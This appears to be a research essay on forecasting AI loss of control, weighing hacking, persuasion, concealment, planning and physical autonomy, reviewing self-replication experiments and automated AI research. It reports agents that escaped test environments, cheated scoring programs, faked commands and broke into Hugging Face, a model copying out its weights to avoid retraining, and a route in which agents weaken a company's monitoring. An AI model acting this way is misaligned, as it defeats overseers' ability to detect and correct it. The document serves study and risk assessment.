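Forecasters who write down in advance what a milestone would mean still have to choose the right ability to track. Self-replication and research automation each draw on several simpler abilities. Five of these recur in accounts of how AI could take control: breaking into computer networks, persuading people, hiding from overseers, planning over long periods, and keeping machines running without human help.

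### Three tests for a candidate

An ability is necessary if AI systems could not take control irreversibly without it. It is sufficient if today's systems could take control once they had it, with no other improvement. It comes first if it reaches a dangerous level before the other candidates do.

The first capability to reach a dangerous level makes a takeover possible only if it is sufficient on its own. If a takeover needs several capabilities, it becomes possible when the last of them arrives. If there are several routes to a takeover, it becomes possible as soon as any one route has everything it needs. Suppose that cyber skill and persuasion reach dangerous levels in 2027, planning in 2028 and concealment in 2030. A route that needs cyber skill and concealment opens in 2030, but one that needs persuasion and planning opens in 2028. A takeover would then become possible in 2028, a year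 after AI became dangerously good at hacking.

The clearest list of requirements comes from RAND, an American research organisation that published a report on AI and human extinction in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes them in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team concluded that an AI would need all four to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people.

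An objective is a propensity rather than a capability, which leaves three capabilities. Extinction is also harder to bring about than loss of control. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. But those scattered survivors might have no way to regain control from AI, so a takeover may not require every capability that extinction does.

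Bollinger and colleagues describe a route that requires no new ability. In their scenario, a defence ministry puts an AI system in charge of military supplies, and the system begins to buy and reroute things in ways nobody intended. Its explanations satisfy the people who check them. By the time the ministry discovers the problem, it depends too heavily on the system to replace it quickly. This is a good argument that none of the five abilities is necessary for loss of control in the broad sense. But the ministry could probably still replace the system slowly and at great cost, so the scenario is weaker evidence about irreversible loss.

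### Breaking into networks

An AI system that could break into almost any network could steal computing power, run where its developer could not find it, and disable the tools people would use to stop it. Bollinger and colleagues think an AI that can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself is close to being able to gather resources and keep itself running in the same way, though no confirmed incident has shown an AI doing so.

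The best measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has models attack them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take human experts about 20 hours. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same model. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

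| Results published in 2026 | Model | Cyber range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | every completed run |
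| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, and the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off one important Windows defence for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services that they should have had to work towards. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The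 Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), and better tools or larger budgets might well improve them.

Of the five abilities, cyber offence is the one that measurements best support as the first to arrive. The strongest reason to doubt that it would bring the first real danger is that an attacker who gets into a network may not be able to keep its owners out, since they can unplug machines, restore backups and change every password. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, cautions that the December results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Governments and criminals have also been breaking into networks for decades without gaining permanent control of the world.

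Epoch AI reports a further argument from sceptics in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. This is weak evidence that cyber skill at GPT-5.5's level is not enough to make loss of control possible, and we can infer little from it about the models that solved Zero Energy.

### Persuading people

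An AI system might persuade an engineer to give it access, so that it wouldn't need to break in, or persuade an official to put off a shutdown. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more tools and permissions. Vermeer's list also includes persuasion, and in one of Kokotajlo's examples of a point of no return, persuasion is the only strong ability that AI has.

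*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7p and AI by about 21p.

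The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters they had coached. Overseers might therefore remove much of a persuasive system's advantage by making it write short, slow replies. They would have reason to take precautions, because participants were bad at noticing falsehoods; whether they felt lied to had almost no correlation with the share of a persuader's claims that were false.

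The strongest reason to doubt that persuasion comes first is that changing a stranger's opinion is much easier than getting someone to betray an employer or give up power. AI's persuasive effect also fades. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign to change what a whole country believes would therefore have to keep persuading people. Fading matters less if the AI needs only one irreversible decision, such as an engineer handing over a password.

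An AI that needs one accomplice could approach many people, but each approach risks exposure. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 would help it, 1 in 100 would report it, and the rest would ignore it. It would then have a 9% chance of finding a helper before anyone reported it. If it became persuasive enough to triple the share of people who would help, that chance would rise to 23%. Cutting the share who would report it by two-thirds would have the same effect, so the value of persuasion depends on how well the AI can stay hidden.

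### Hiding from overseers

People can undo a great deal if they notice it in time, so an AI system that could hide its actions would have more time to do everything else it was trying to do. This is why Vermeer's list groups concealment with persuasion. Researchers have observed modest progress in AI systems' ability to get around human oversight.

Concealment is necessary only while people are watching and would step in. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigation and AI safety, and found that people watch AI agents less closely as the agents prove useful. They check outputs less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. Concealment is also not sufficient, because a system that could only hide would pose no threat.

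Whether concealment comes first depends on what the system has to hide. An intention leaves few traces, so AI may learn to hide intentions early. A takeover would be much harder to hide because it would use computing power, money and network traffic. Bollinger and colleagues note that the most capable models run on the machines of a few cloud companies, which could watch for unusual use. This is the best reason to think dangerous concealment will arrive late, although it would be weaker if capable models could run on private hardware.

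### Planning over months and years

A plan for taking control would have to survive setbacks and opponents who adapted to it. Carlsmith listed making and carrying out plans as one of three properties of a dangerous system. Planning stands out among the five abilities because it can make up for gaps in the others. Political leaders, for example, rarely know how to pick a lock or repair a power station, but they can find people who do.

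No public test comes close to measuring this. AISI's cyber ranges require sustained planning, but even GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy lasted only about 43 hours. Bollinger and colleagues describe a different kind of test, in which an AI agent developed an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. This cost about $1,000, and a person intervened only once, unnecessarily. Partway through, the agent reorganised its work to cut its running costs to a tenth. It also invented a phone number instead of asking its operators for the right one, and nobody noticed until they read the logs.

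Apple wasn't trying to stop the agent, and neither test lasted for months. The strongest reason to expect strategic planning to develop late is that it's hard to practise. A model can attempt a hacking exercise thousands of times and learn immediately whether each attempt worked, but a two-year plan against intelligent opponents gives one result after two years. Developers could train models on simulated conflicts instead, but nobody knows how well that skill would carry over to real ones.

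Planning is probably necessary for a deliberate takeover by a single system. It would matter less if control were lost gradually, as in the ministry scenario, or if many systems acted separately.

### Running the physical world without people

People supply the electricity, cooling and replacement parts that data centres need. As long as this is true, they can in principle stop any AI system by refusing to work for it. An AI that could maintain power stations, chip factories and the robots that repaired them would no longer depend on people. Vermeer considers this ability necessary for an AI to cause human extinction, because the AI would have to keep operating after society had collapsed.

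Nobody seems to have built a test for this ability comparable to AISI's cyber ranges. This ability will probably arrive last of the five, because factories and large numbers of robots take years to build and people can see them being built.

An AI may not need to be able to run infrastructure without people before it can take control. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that an AI that had taken control would be in no hurry, because it would probably keep that control indefinitely. It could therefore leave people running the power stations until it had built replacements for the workers. Refusing to work would help only if enough people refused together, and an AI with weapons or control of food supplies could make that very dangerous.

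After a takeover, an AI could also keep running for a time without any human help. If 2% of a data centre's machines failed each month and nobody repaired them, half would still work after almost three years, as long as the electricity stayed on. Electricity is a more urgent problem for the AI than repairs, so people have a real advantage while they control the supply.

### Two safe abilities, one dangerous system

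Many people think only a combination is dangerous, since none of the five looks sufficient alone. Vermeer's list is one version of this view. Stix and colleagues offer another: the world enters a "state of vulnerability" once AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, tools, permissions and capabilities to cause loss of control if something went wrong.

Suppose people can recover as long as an AI system holds fewer than 50 networks when they discover it. An ordinary system breaks into one network every two days, and people notice it after two days. A second system breaks in eight times as fast, a third goes unnoticed eight times as long, and a fourth does both. The table shows how many networks each system would hold when discovered.

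| | People notice after 2 days | People notice after 16 days |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks into half a network a day | 1 | 8 |
| Breaks into four networks a day | 8 | 64 |

A system that was only fast at hacking or only good at hiding would hold eight networks, far short of 50. A tester who measured each ability separately would find that it added seven networks to a baseline of one, and might expect a system with both to hold 15. It would hold 64, because each ability multiplies the number of networks held by eight.

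Separate tests of hacking and concealment don't show what a model could do with both. A cyber range without monitoring measures how fast a model breaks in, but not how long it would go unnoticed. A test of concealment on a harmless task doesn't measure how fast the model breaks in. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which would test the two together. Covering every combination would take many tests, since five abilities can combine in 26 ways, even before accounting for how strong each one is.

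AISI's results already differ between tests of single skills and tests that combine them. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises, which test skills in isolation, but finished the 32-step attack in only 30% of attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a 30% success rate would mean getting each one right 96.3% of the time. Doubling the success rate to 60% would require 98.4% per step. Real steps vary in difficulty and allow second tries, but a two-point improvement in each skill would be easy to miss in separate tests.

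The combination view can also make people too relaxed, because each extra requirement seems to make disaster less likely. If each of four abilities had an independent 50% chance of arriving by some date, the chance of having all four by then would be about 6%. But abilities that come from the same training are unlikely to be independent, and if all four tended to arrive together, the chance could be close to 50%. The models that solved Zero Energy were general-purpose systems, which suggests that progress in hacking partly reflects progress in other abilities.

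### Why the order matters

A system strong in cyber offence but weak in planning would break into many networks, set off alarms, and take things that gave it no lasting advantage. The damage might be enormous, but people would know about it and could repair the networks and delay the release of the next system.

At that stage, the greater danger may come from people who do the planning themselves. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. These attacks are misuse rather than loss of control, because a person still directs the AI. They may raise the level of capability at which loss of control becomes possible, by forcing organisations to improve their defences before AI gets better at planning.

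A system strong in planning but weak in hacking would cause far fewer incidents. It could do useful work while it waited for a better chance, and receive more authority as people came to trust it. A cyber test would correctly show that it was a poor hacker, but it might get the missing skill by paying someone or using another AI system. Loss of control could then become possible when somebody connected the two systems, even though neither had improved.

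Better network security would help most against an AI system that is strong at hacking. Guarding against one that is strong at planning requires limits on what any system may do and on how much an institution depends on it. Stix and colleagues recommend giving every system only the permissions its task requires, which would help in both cases.

So far, cyber skill seems to be slightly ahead of planning. AISI found that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow cyber tasks, but only matched Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on long attacks that required planning. That puts its planning about three months behind its narrow cyber skill. Taking control would require a much longer plan than any of these attacks, so the gap there is probably wider, and people may have more than three months to learn from AIs that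 can hack but plan poorly before more capable planners arrive.

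## Do self-replication and escapes from test environments mark the threshold?

Many researchers came to treat self-replication as a red line because, to stop an AI system that had copied itself to other machines, people would have to find and disable every copy. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that there would be "no single off switch".

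AI models have copied themselves in several experiments, and in 2026 AI agents broke out of their test environments and into other companies' systems. No publicly known case has led to a lasting loss of control.

### What an escaped copy would still need

In November 2024, METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, an analysis of what AI agents would have to do after escaping to become a serious danger. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the agents would need income, computing power and a way to evade shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier to any of these, and thought that rogue agents could multiply until they could do as much work as thousands or even millions of people.

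METR's researchers had expected income to be an obstacle for AI agents. They changed their minds after considering frauds such as business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier and ask for a payment. Agents that captured 5% of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The researchers had also expected agents without a legal identity to struggle to get AI chips, but concluded that the agents could buy chips at retail or rent them through shell companies. If the agents had expert-level cyber skill and ran on hidden clusters of computers, the researchers thought it would probably be impractical for the authorities to find the clusters and shut them down.

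METR's staff disagreed about whether minimally capable agents would ever reach a dangerous scale, which they put at more than 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Air and colleagues quote rental prices of about $2.50 to $4 an hour per chip. At those prices, 10,000 chips would cost between $220 million and $350 million a year, roughly what the fraud might bring in.

Agents might still fail even though no barrier is decisive. Anyone renting 10,000 chips is a large customer, and cloud companies could check who is paying. To take 5% of a criminal market, agents would have to compete with the criminals already in it, who can use AI too. The escaped copies would stop improving unless they could train new models, while the people hunting them could use newer ones. A rogue population might therefore have to become dangerous quickly or fall behind.

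PulseAugur's automated news summary *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* reports that METR gave low priority to a separate test threshold for rogue replication, preferring to test general autonomy and the ability to adapt.

### The announcement of December 2024

A month after METR's analysis, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai et al., 2024) reported that two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, had already crossed that line. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, connected each model to software that let it type commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself there, and left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five.

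The setup left out nearly everything in METR's analysis. The model's files were already in the folder where it started, and the computer had eight powerful chips, enough to run two copies at once. The model did not have to break into anything, pay for anything or hide from anyone. In these ten trials the copy also stayed on the same computer, so unplugging it would have stopped both. (In earlier trials, Pan and colleagues had seen a system copy itself to a second computer on a local network.)

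The models did not decide to replicate. Even in a demonstration of "shutdown avoidance", the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown and ordered the system to copy itself first. Some failures were basic, such as when one system suspected a software conflict and ended the trial by shutting down the program running its own model.

Pan and colleagues showed that by late 2024, models well behind the best could copy their own files and get a second copy running. In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the group defended its approach by saying that it tested the whole process, while earlier evaluations had tested separate subtasks. This is fair, because a model that can do each part may still fail to put them together. But the process they tested was only a small part of what a rogue system would have to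 do.

### Testing more of the steps

AISI published a broader set of tests, RepliBench, in April 2025. It covers obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing the model there, and keeping it running. In one task, a model must pass the identity checks that financial companies require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models were above 60%.

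AISI still considered models unlikely to replicate themselves successfully in real conditions. The tests are simplified, and in real conditions a model would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves and keep their access. AISI had seen no model try to replicate without being told to.

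Some ways of scoring RepliBench are generous. Air and colleagues note that on 15 of the 20 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A model could reach that standard with a success rate of only 7% per try. Failed tries have few consequences in a laboratory, but a real bank might become suspicious after nine failed identity checks.

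Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested hacking and copying together. They told each model to break into a server with a planted weakness and install a working AI model on it. Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The table gives results for three versions of Claude, excluding attempts in which the model refused.

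| Model | Released | Took full control of the server | Got the copied model running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) |

All three could break into these easy targets, so the rise from 6% to 81% came from improvements in moving and setting up the model, not from better hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in none of its 47 attempts, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36. GPT-5.4 also refused to take part more than half the time.

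Some of the Qwen models copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on one chip, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts. In a longer demonstration, a person gave it a single instruction, and over the next 2 hours and 41 minutes it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy broke into the next machine and started another copy there.

Unlike in the Fudan experiment, unplugging one machine would not have stopped all the copies in this demonstration. But the servers had none of the usual defences, each had the expensive chips the model needed, and the researchers told the model which server to attack. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers is probably the main obstacle to replication in the real world.

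Each copy of the model took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If every copy made another one each hour, a single copy would become more than a million in 20 hours. Companies typically take 10 days to notice an intruder, so an outbreak would run out of suitable servers long before most companies noticed it. Its final size would depend on how many vulnerable servers had AI chips and how quickly their owners could secure them, and testing the model can't measure either.

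Self-replication is not sufficient for irreversible loss of control. Ordinary computer worms have copied themselves from machine to machine for decades, and people have cleaned up after them. An AI system could be much harder to remove because it could change its methods in response to attempts to remove it, but that would depend on its skill at countering opponents as well as its ability to copy itself.

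### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not need to replicate themselves, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to take ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack.

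The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had impossible tasks and had already worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating. They expected the scoring program to also check how they had found each answer, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scoring program did not make this check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

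OpenAI's account also shows how long the activity went on.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent gains internet access it was not supposed to have |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opens an investigation after an outage; its repairs also wipe the agents' messages |
| 8 July | Agents re-establish their communication and internet access |
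| 11 July | Agents begin running commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the test runs |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The alert that exposed the activity came 68 days after the first message. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May, but the people leading the response to the July outage did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. By the time OpenAI intervened, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

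Recovery was fairly quick once people understood what was happening. OpenAI stopped the test runs, quarantined the weights of the internal model mainly responsible, and delayed some training. It reports no effect on customer data. Hugging Face had been dealing with the intrusion independently. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it had already cancelled the stolen login credentials when OpenAI asked it to.

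OpenAI was running the agents and could have stopped them at any time, but for weeks nobody with the authority to do so understood what the agents were doing or knew that they should be stopped. The usual argument about self-replication assumes a different problem, in which people know about a rogue system but can't reach every copy.

The repairs in early July removed the agents' messages and some of their access, but new agents restored both when testing resumed. This did not require any plan to survive a clean-up. OpenAI was still running the model on the same tests, so the new agents faced the same kind of impossible tasks and had the same tendency to cheat.

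There have been similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

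### Could the agents have kept control?

People recovered from the Hugging Face incident, which could mean that the agents were too weak to keep control or that they never tried to.

Some evidence suggests that they were too weak. Earlier in 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that they could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. The models were noticeably worse at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating opponents than at engineering. The events of July fit this assessment, since the agents were active for weeks while people overlooked them, but stopped soon after OpenAI investigated. The agents were also badly organised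 at times. OpenAI found agents complaining that others were blocking their work and ignoring requests to pause.

There is better evidence that the agents did not try to keep control. They were trying to get a good score, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they wanted lasting power. A Hugging Face employee who worked on its report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents did try to conceal their actions, but they were trying to fool the scoring program rather than human investigators. METR found faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong also describes an agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

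How much a recovery should reassure us depends on how likely capable agents would have been to try. Let p be the probability, before the incident, that the agents could have taken lasting control, and let q be the chance that they would have tried if they could. Suppose for simplicity that capable agents always succeed if they try. After a recovery, the probability that they were capable falls to

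p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If p is 10% and q is 80%, a recovery reduces the probability to about 2%. If q is 0.5%, the probability stays at almost 10%. Even 44 recoveries in a row would lower it only to about 8%, assuming q is 0.5% each time and the incidents are otherwise independent. Even a large number of recoveries is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is high if the systems involved had little tendency to seek control.

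The two values of q come from an experiment on a much narrower behaviour. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and others, which tested Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model. After training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, the model copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group. Since propensity can change that much with the circumstances, the fact that the agents made no bid for lasting control in July is a poor guide to what similar agents would do with a different goal.

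Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She was comparing the scale of the agents' cooperation, the ambition of their goals and how deceptive they were. These are mostly matters of propensity rather than capability, and her estimate does not locate the danger threshold. But she makes a good argument that the recovery should not reassure people much, because the agents made little effort to be stealthy or plan for the long term, and could easily have made more if they had been trying to fool people.

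In Cotra's account of what might come next, an AI system could take control without copying itself across the internet. She expected agents to be capable of a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within about six months, or by early 2027. Such agents could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models while the company kept paying for the computing power. If the company also handed them more and more of its work, they might eventually control it. They would not need the income, chips or hidden clusters in METR's 2024 analysis. Self-replication outside the developer's computers would then be neither necessary nor sufficient for loss of control, and a developer that tested only for it could miss this route.

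Her route also has obstacles. People at the company would have to overlook the deployment for long enough, and the newer models would have to side with it. OpenAI took a long time to understand what its agents were doing, so it is easier to believe than it was before July that people would miss the deployment. There is less evidence about whether the newer models would side with it, though it is a bad sign that the agents were ready to help one another at some cost to their own tasks.

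### Telling weakness from lack of interest

Investigators could look for signs that agents tried to keep operating despite efforts to stop them, such as attempts to copy weights, set up access that would survive the end of a test, or obtain computing power outside the developer's control. If capable agents made serious attempts and people defeated them, that would be evidence that the threshold was higher than feared. Without such attempts, regaining control would show little about whether the agents could have succeeded.

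People outside the company could see some of these signs. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for unexpected connections between computers. They rate signs of replication across computer networks as highly informative but hard for outsiders to detect, unless regulators give them access to private data. A search that found nothing would be stronger evidence against a large deployment than against a few copies on private machines.

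Researchers could also test whether the models lacked ability or motive. They could recreate the conditions of the July incident on sealed computers, tell the same models to keep control for as long as possible, and have a skilled security team try to remove them. If the models lost control within hours despite trying hard, that would support the view that they were too weak. If they held out for weeks, that would suggest the July incident ended harmlessly because they lacked the motive rather than the ability to keep control. In a second version, researchers could give the models the same opportunity without the instruction and measure how often they still tried to keep control.

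Outsiders would need much more access to do this than they usually get. METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data. OpenAI gave METR's team more than a thousand transcripts and let it work on site for six days, but kept the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says no redaction affected its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

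The experiment could underestimate the danger, because a model might recognise the exercise and hold back, and because an AI company's security team might be better prepared than the people who would face a real escape. A long holdout time would therefore be stronger evidence of danger than a short one would be of safety. But if researchers repeated the exercise with each new model against the same defenders, they could at least see whether the models were getting harder to remove.

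## Does automated AI research mark the threshold?

If researchers repeated that exercise with each new model, the time between rounds would depend on how quickly AI companies built the next model. AI already does part of that work, which creates a feedback loop in which AI systems do research on algorithms, better algorithms produce better AI systems, and those systems do further research faster.

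A feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research could make AI far more capable within months, or it could slow almost to a stop. Even if it kept accelerating, people would not necessarily have lost control.

### When does the loop keep accelerating?

Better AI systems add research labour, but their research also uses up the easiest ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy model to show what happens when one effect outweighs the other. The model covers only software (algorithms, training methods and data) and keeps the amount of hardware fixed.

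A hypothetical company's computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before in the first version of the model, and one and a half times as many in the second.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, first version | Time | Papers needed, second version | Time |
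|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Progress slows in the first version, even though the workforce keeps doubling. In the second, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so the model, taken literally, reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Real software would reach physical limits first, though nobody knows how far away they are.

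Eth and Davidson express this balance as r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Each software doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the first version and 1.7 in the second.

The history of human research gives some idea of r because it shows how much extra effort each improvement took. Eth and Davidson cite estimates from Epoch AI, whose median for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem.

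These numbers are modest evidence for acceleration, but they rely on a crude measure of effort, the number of researchers in a field. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) consider the evidence suggestive but highly uncertain, and think targeted experiments would be the best way to improve it.

### The computing power that experiments need

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

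Suppose that progress rises with the square root of labour and the square root of computing power for experiments. A company with a hundred times as much labour but the same computing power would then progress ten times as fast. If instead every idea needed a fixed amount of computing power to test, extra labour would add nothing once all the computing power was in use. Economists have tried to estimate how well labour can substitute for experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

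Eth and Davidson think AI might get around the shortage, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) identifies another limit. More efficient AI gives a company more labour, but only for tasks AI can already do. The remaining tasks eventually hold up everything else, so the loop can keep accelerating only if AI also learns to do more of them.

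### Cotra's calculation

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers to have this effect. She had not worked on METR's investigation and had not seen the evidence that Anthropic removed from the public report.

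Cotra first separates algorithms from the computing power used for training. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total has doubled from two units to four, and computing power still contributes one, algorithms must now contribute three, which means they are improving three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as computing power, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra suggests a range of 2.5 to 3 times, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

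Her second step assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important, as in the square-root example. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace. She thinks that after several months, AI may need to speed up labour about tenfold. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which would help much more than giving each of them a team of ten.

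| What has to speed up | By how much | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | 2 times | METR is right, and AI is the main cause |
| Algorithms | 2.5 to 3 times | Computing power for training grows no faster than before |
| Research labour at first | 4 to 9 times | Labour and experiments are equally important |
| Research labour now | about 10 times | Ideas get harder to find, and hiring does not speed up |

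The result depends heavily on these assumptions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3 times. By the same method, the initial labour speed-up would be from 2 to 25 times. If labour were only half as important as experiments, even her central case would require a speed-up of 8 to 27 times instead of 4 to 9.

Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to her figure. But METR considered these reports very weak evidence, because they came from quick, informal polls and one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's. Because the range is so wide, the match adds little support for her figure.

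If better models speed up researchers even more, the acceleration will compound, and Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how much each improvement in models speeds up the next, which a single measurement of speed can't show.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of that strength in September 2026. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue even if staff and computing power stopped growing. They assume that algorithms improve in proportion to research effort, as they roughly have in the past. The loop then sustains itself if an improvement in algorithms makes AI good enough to increase research effort by at least as much.

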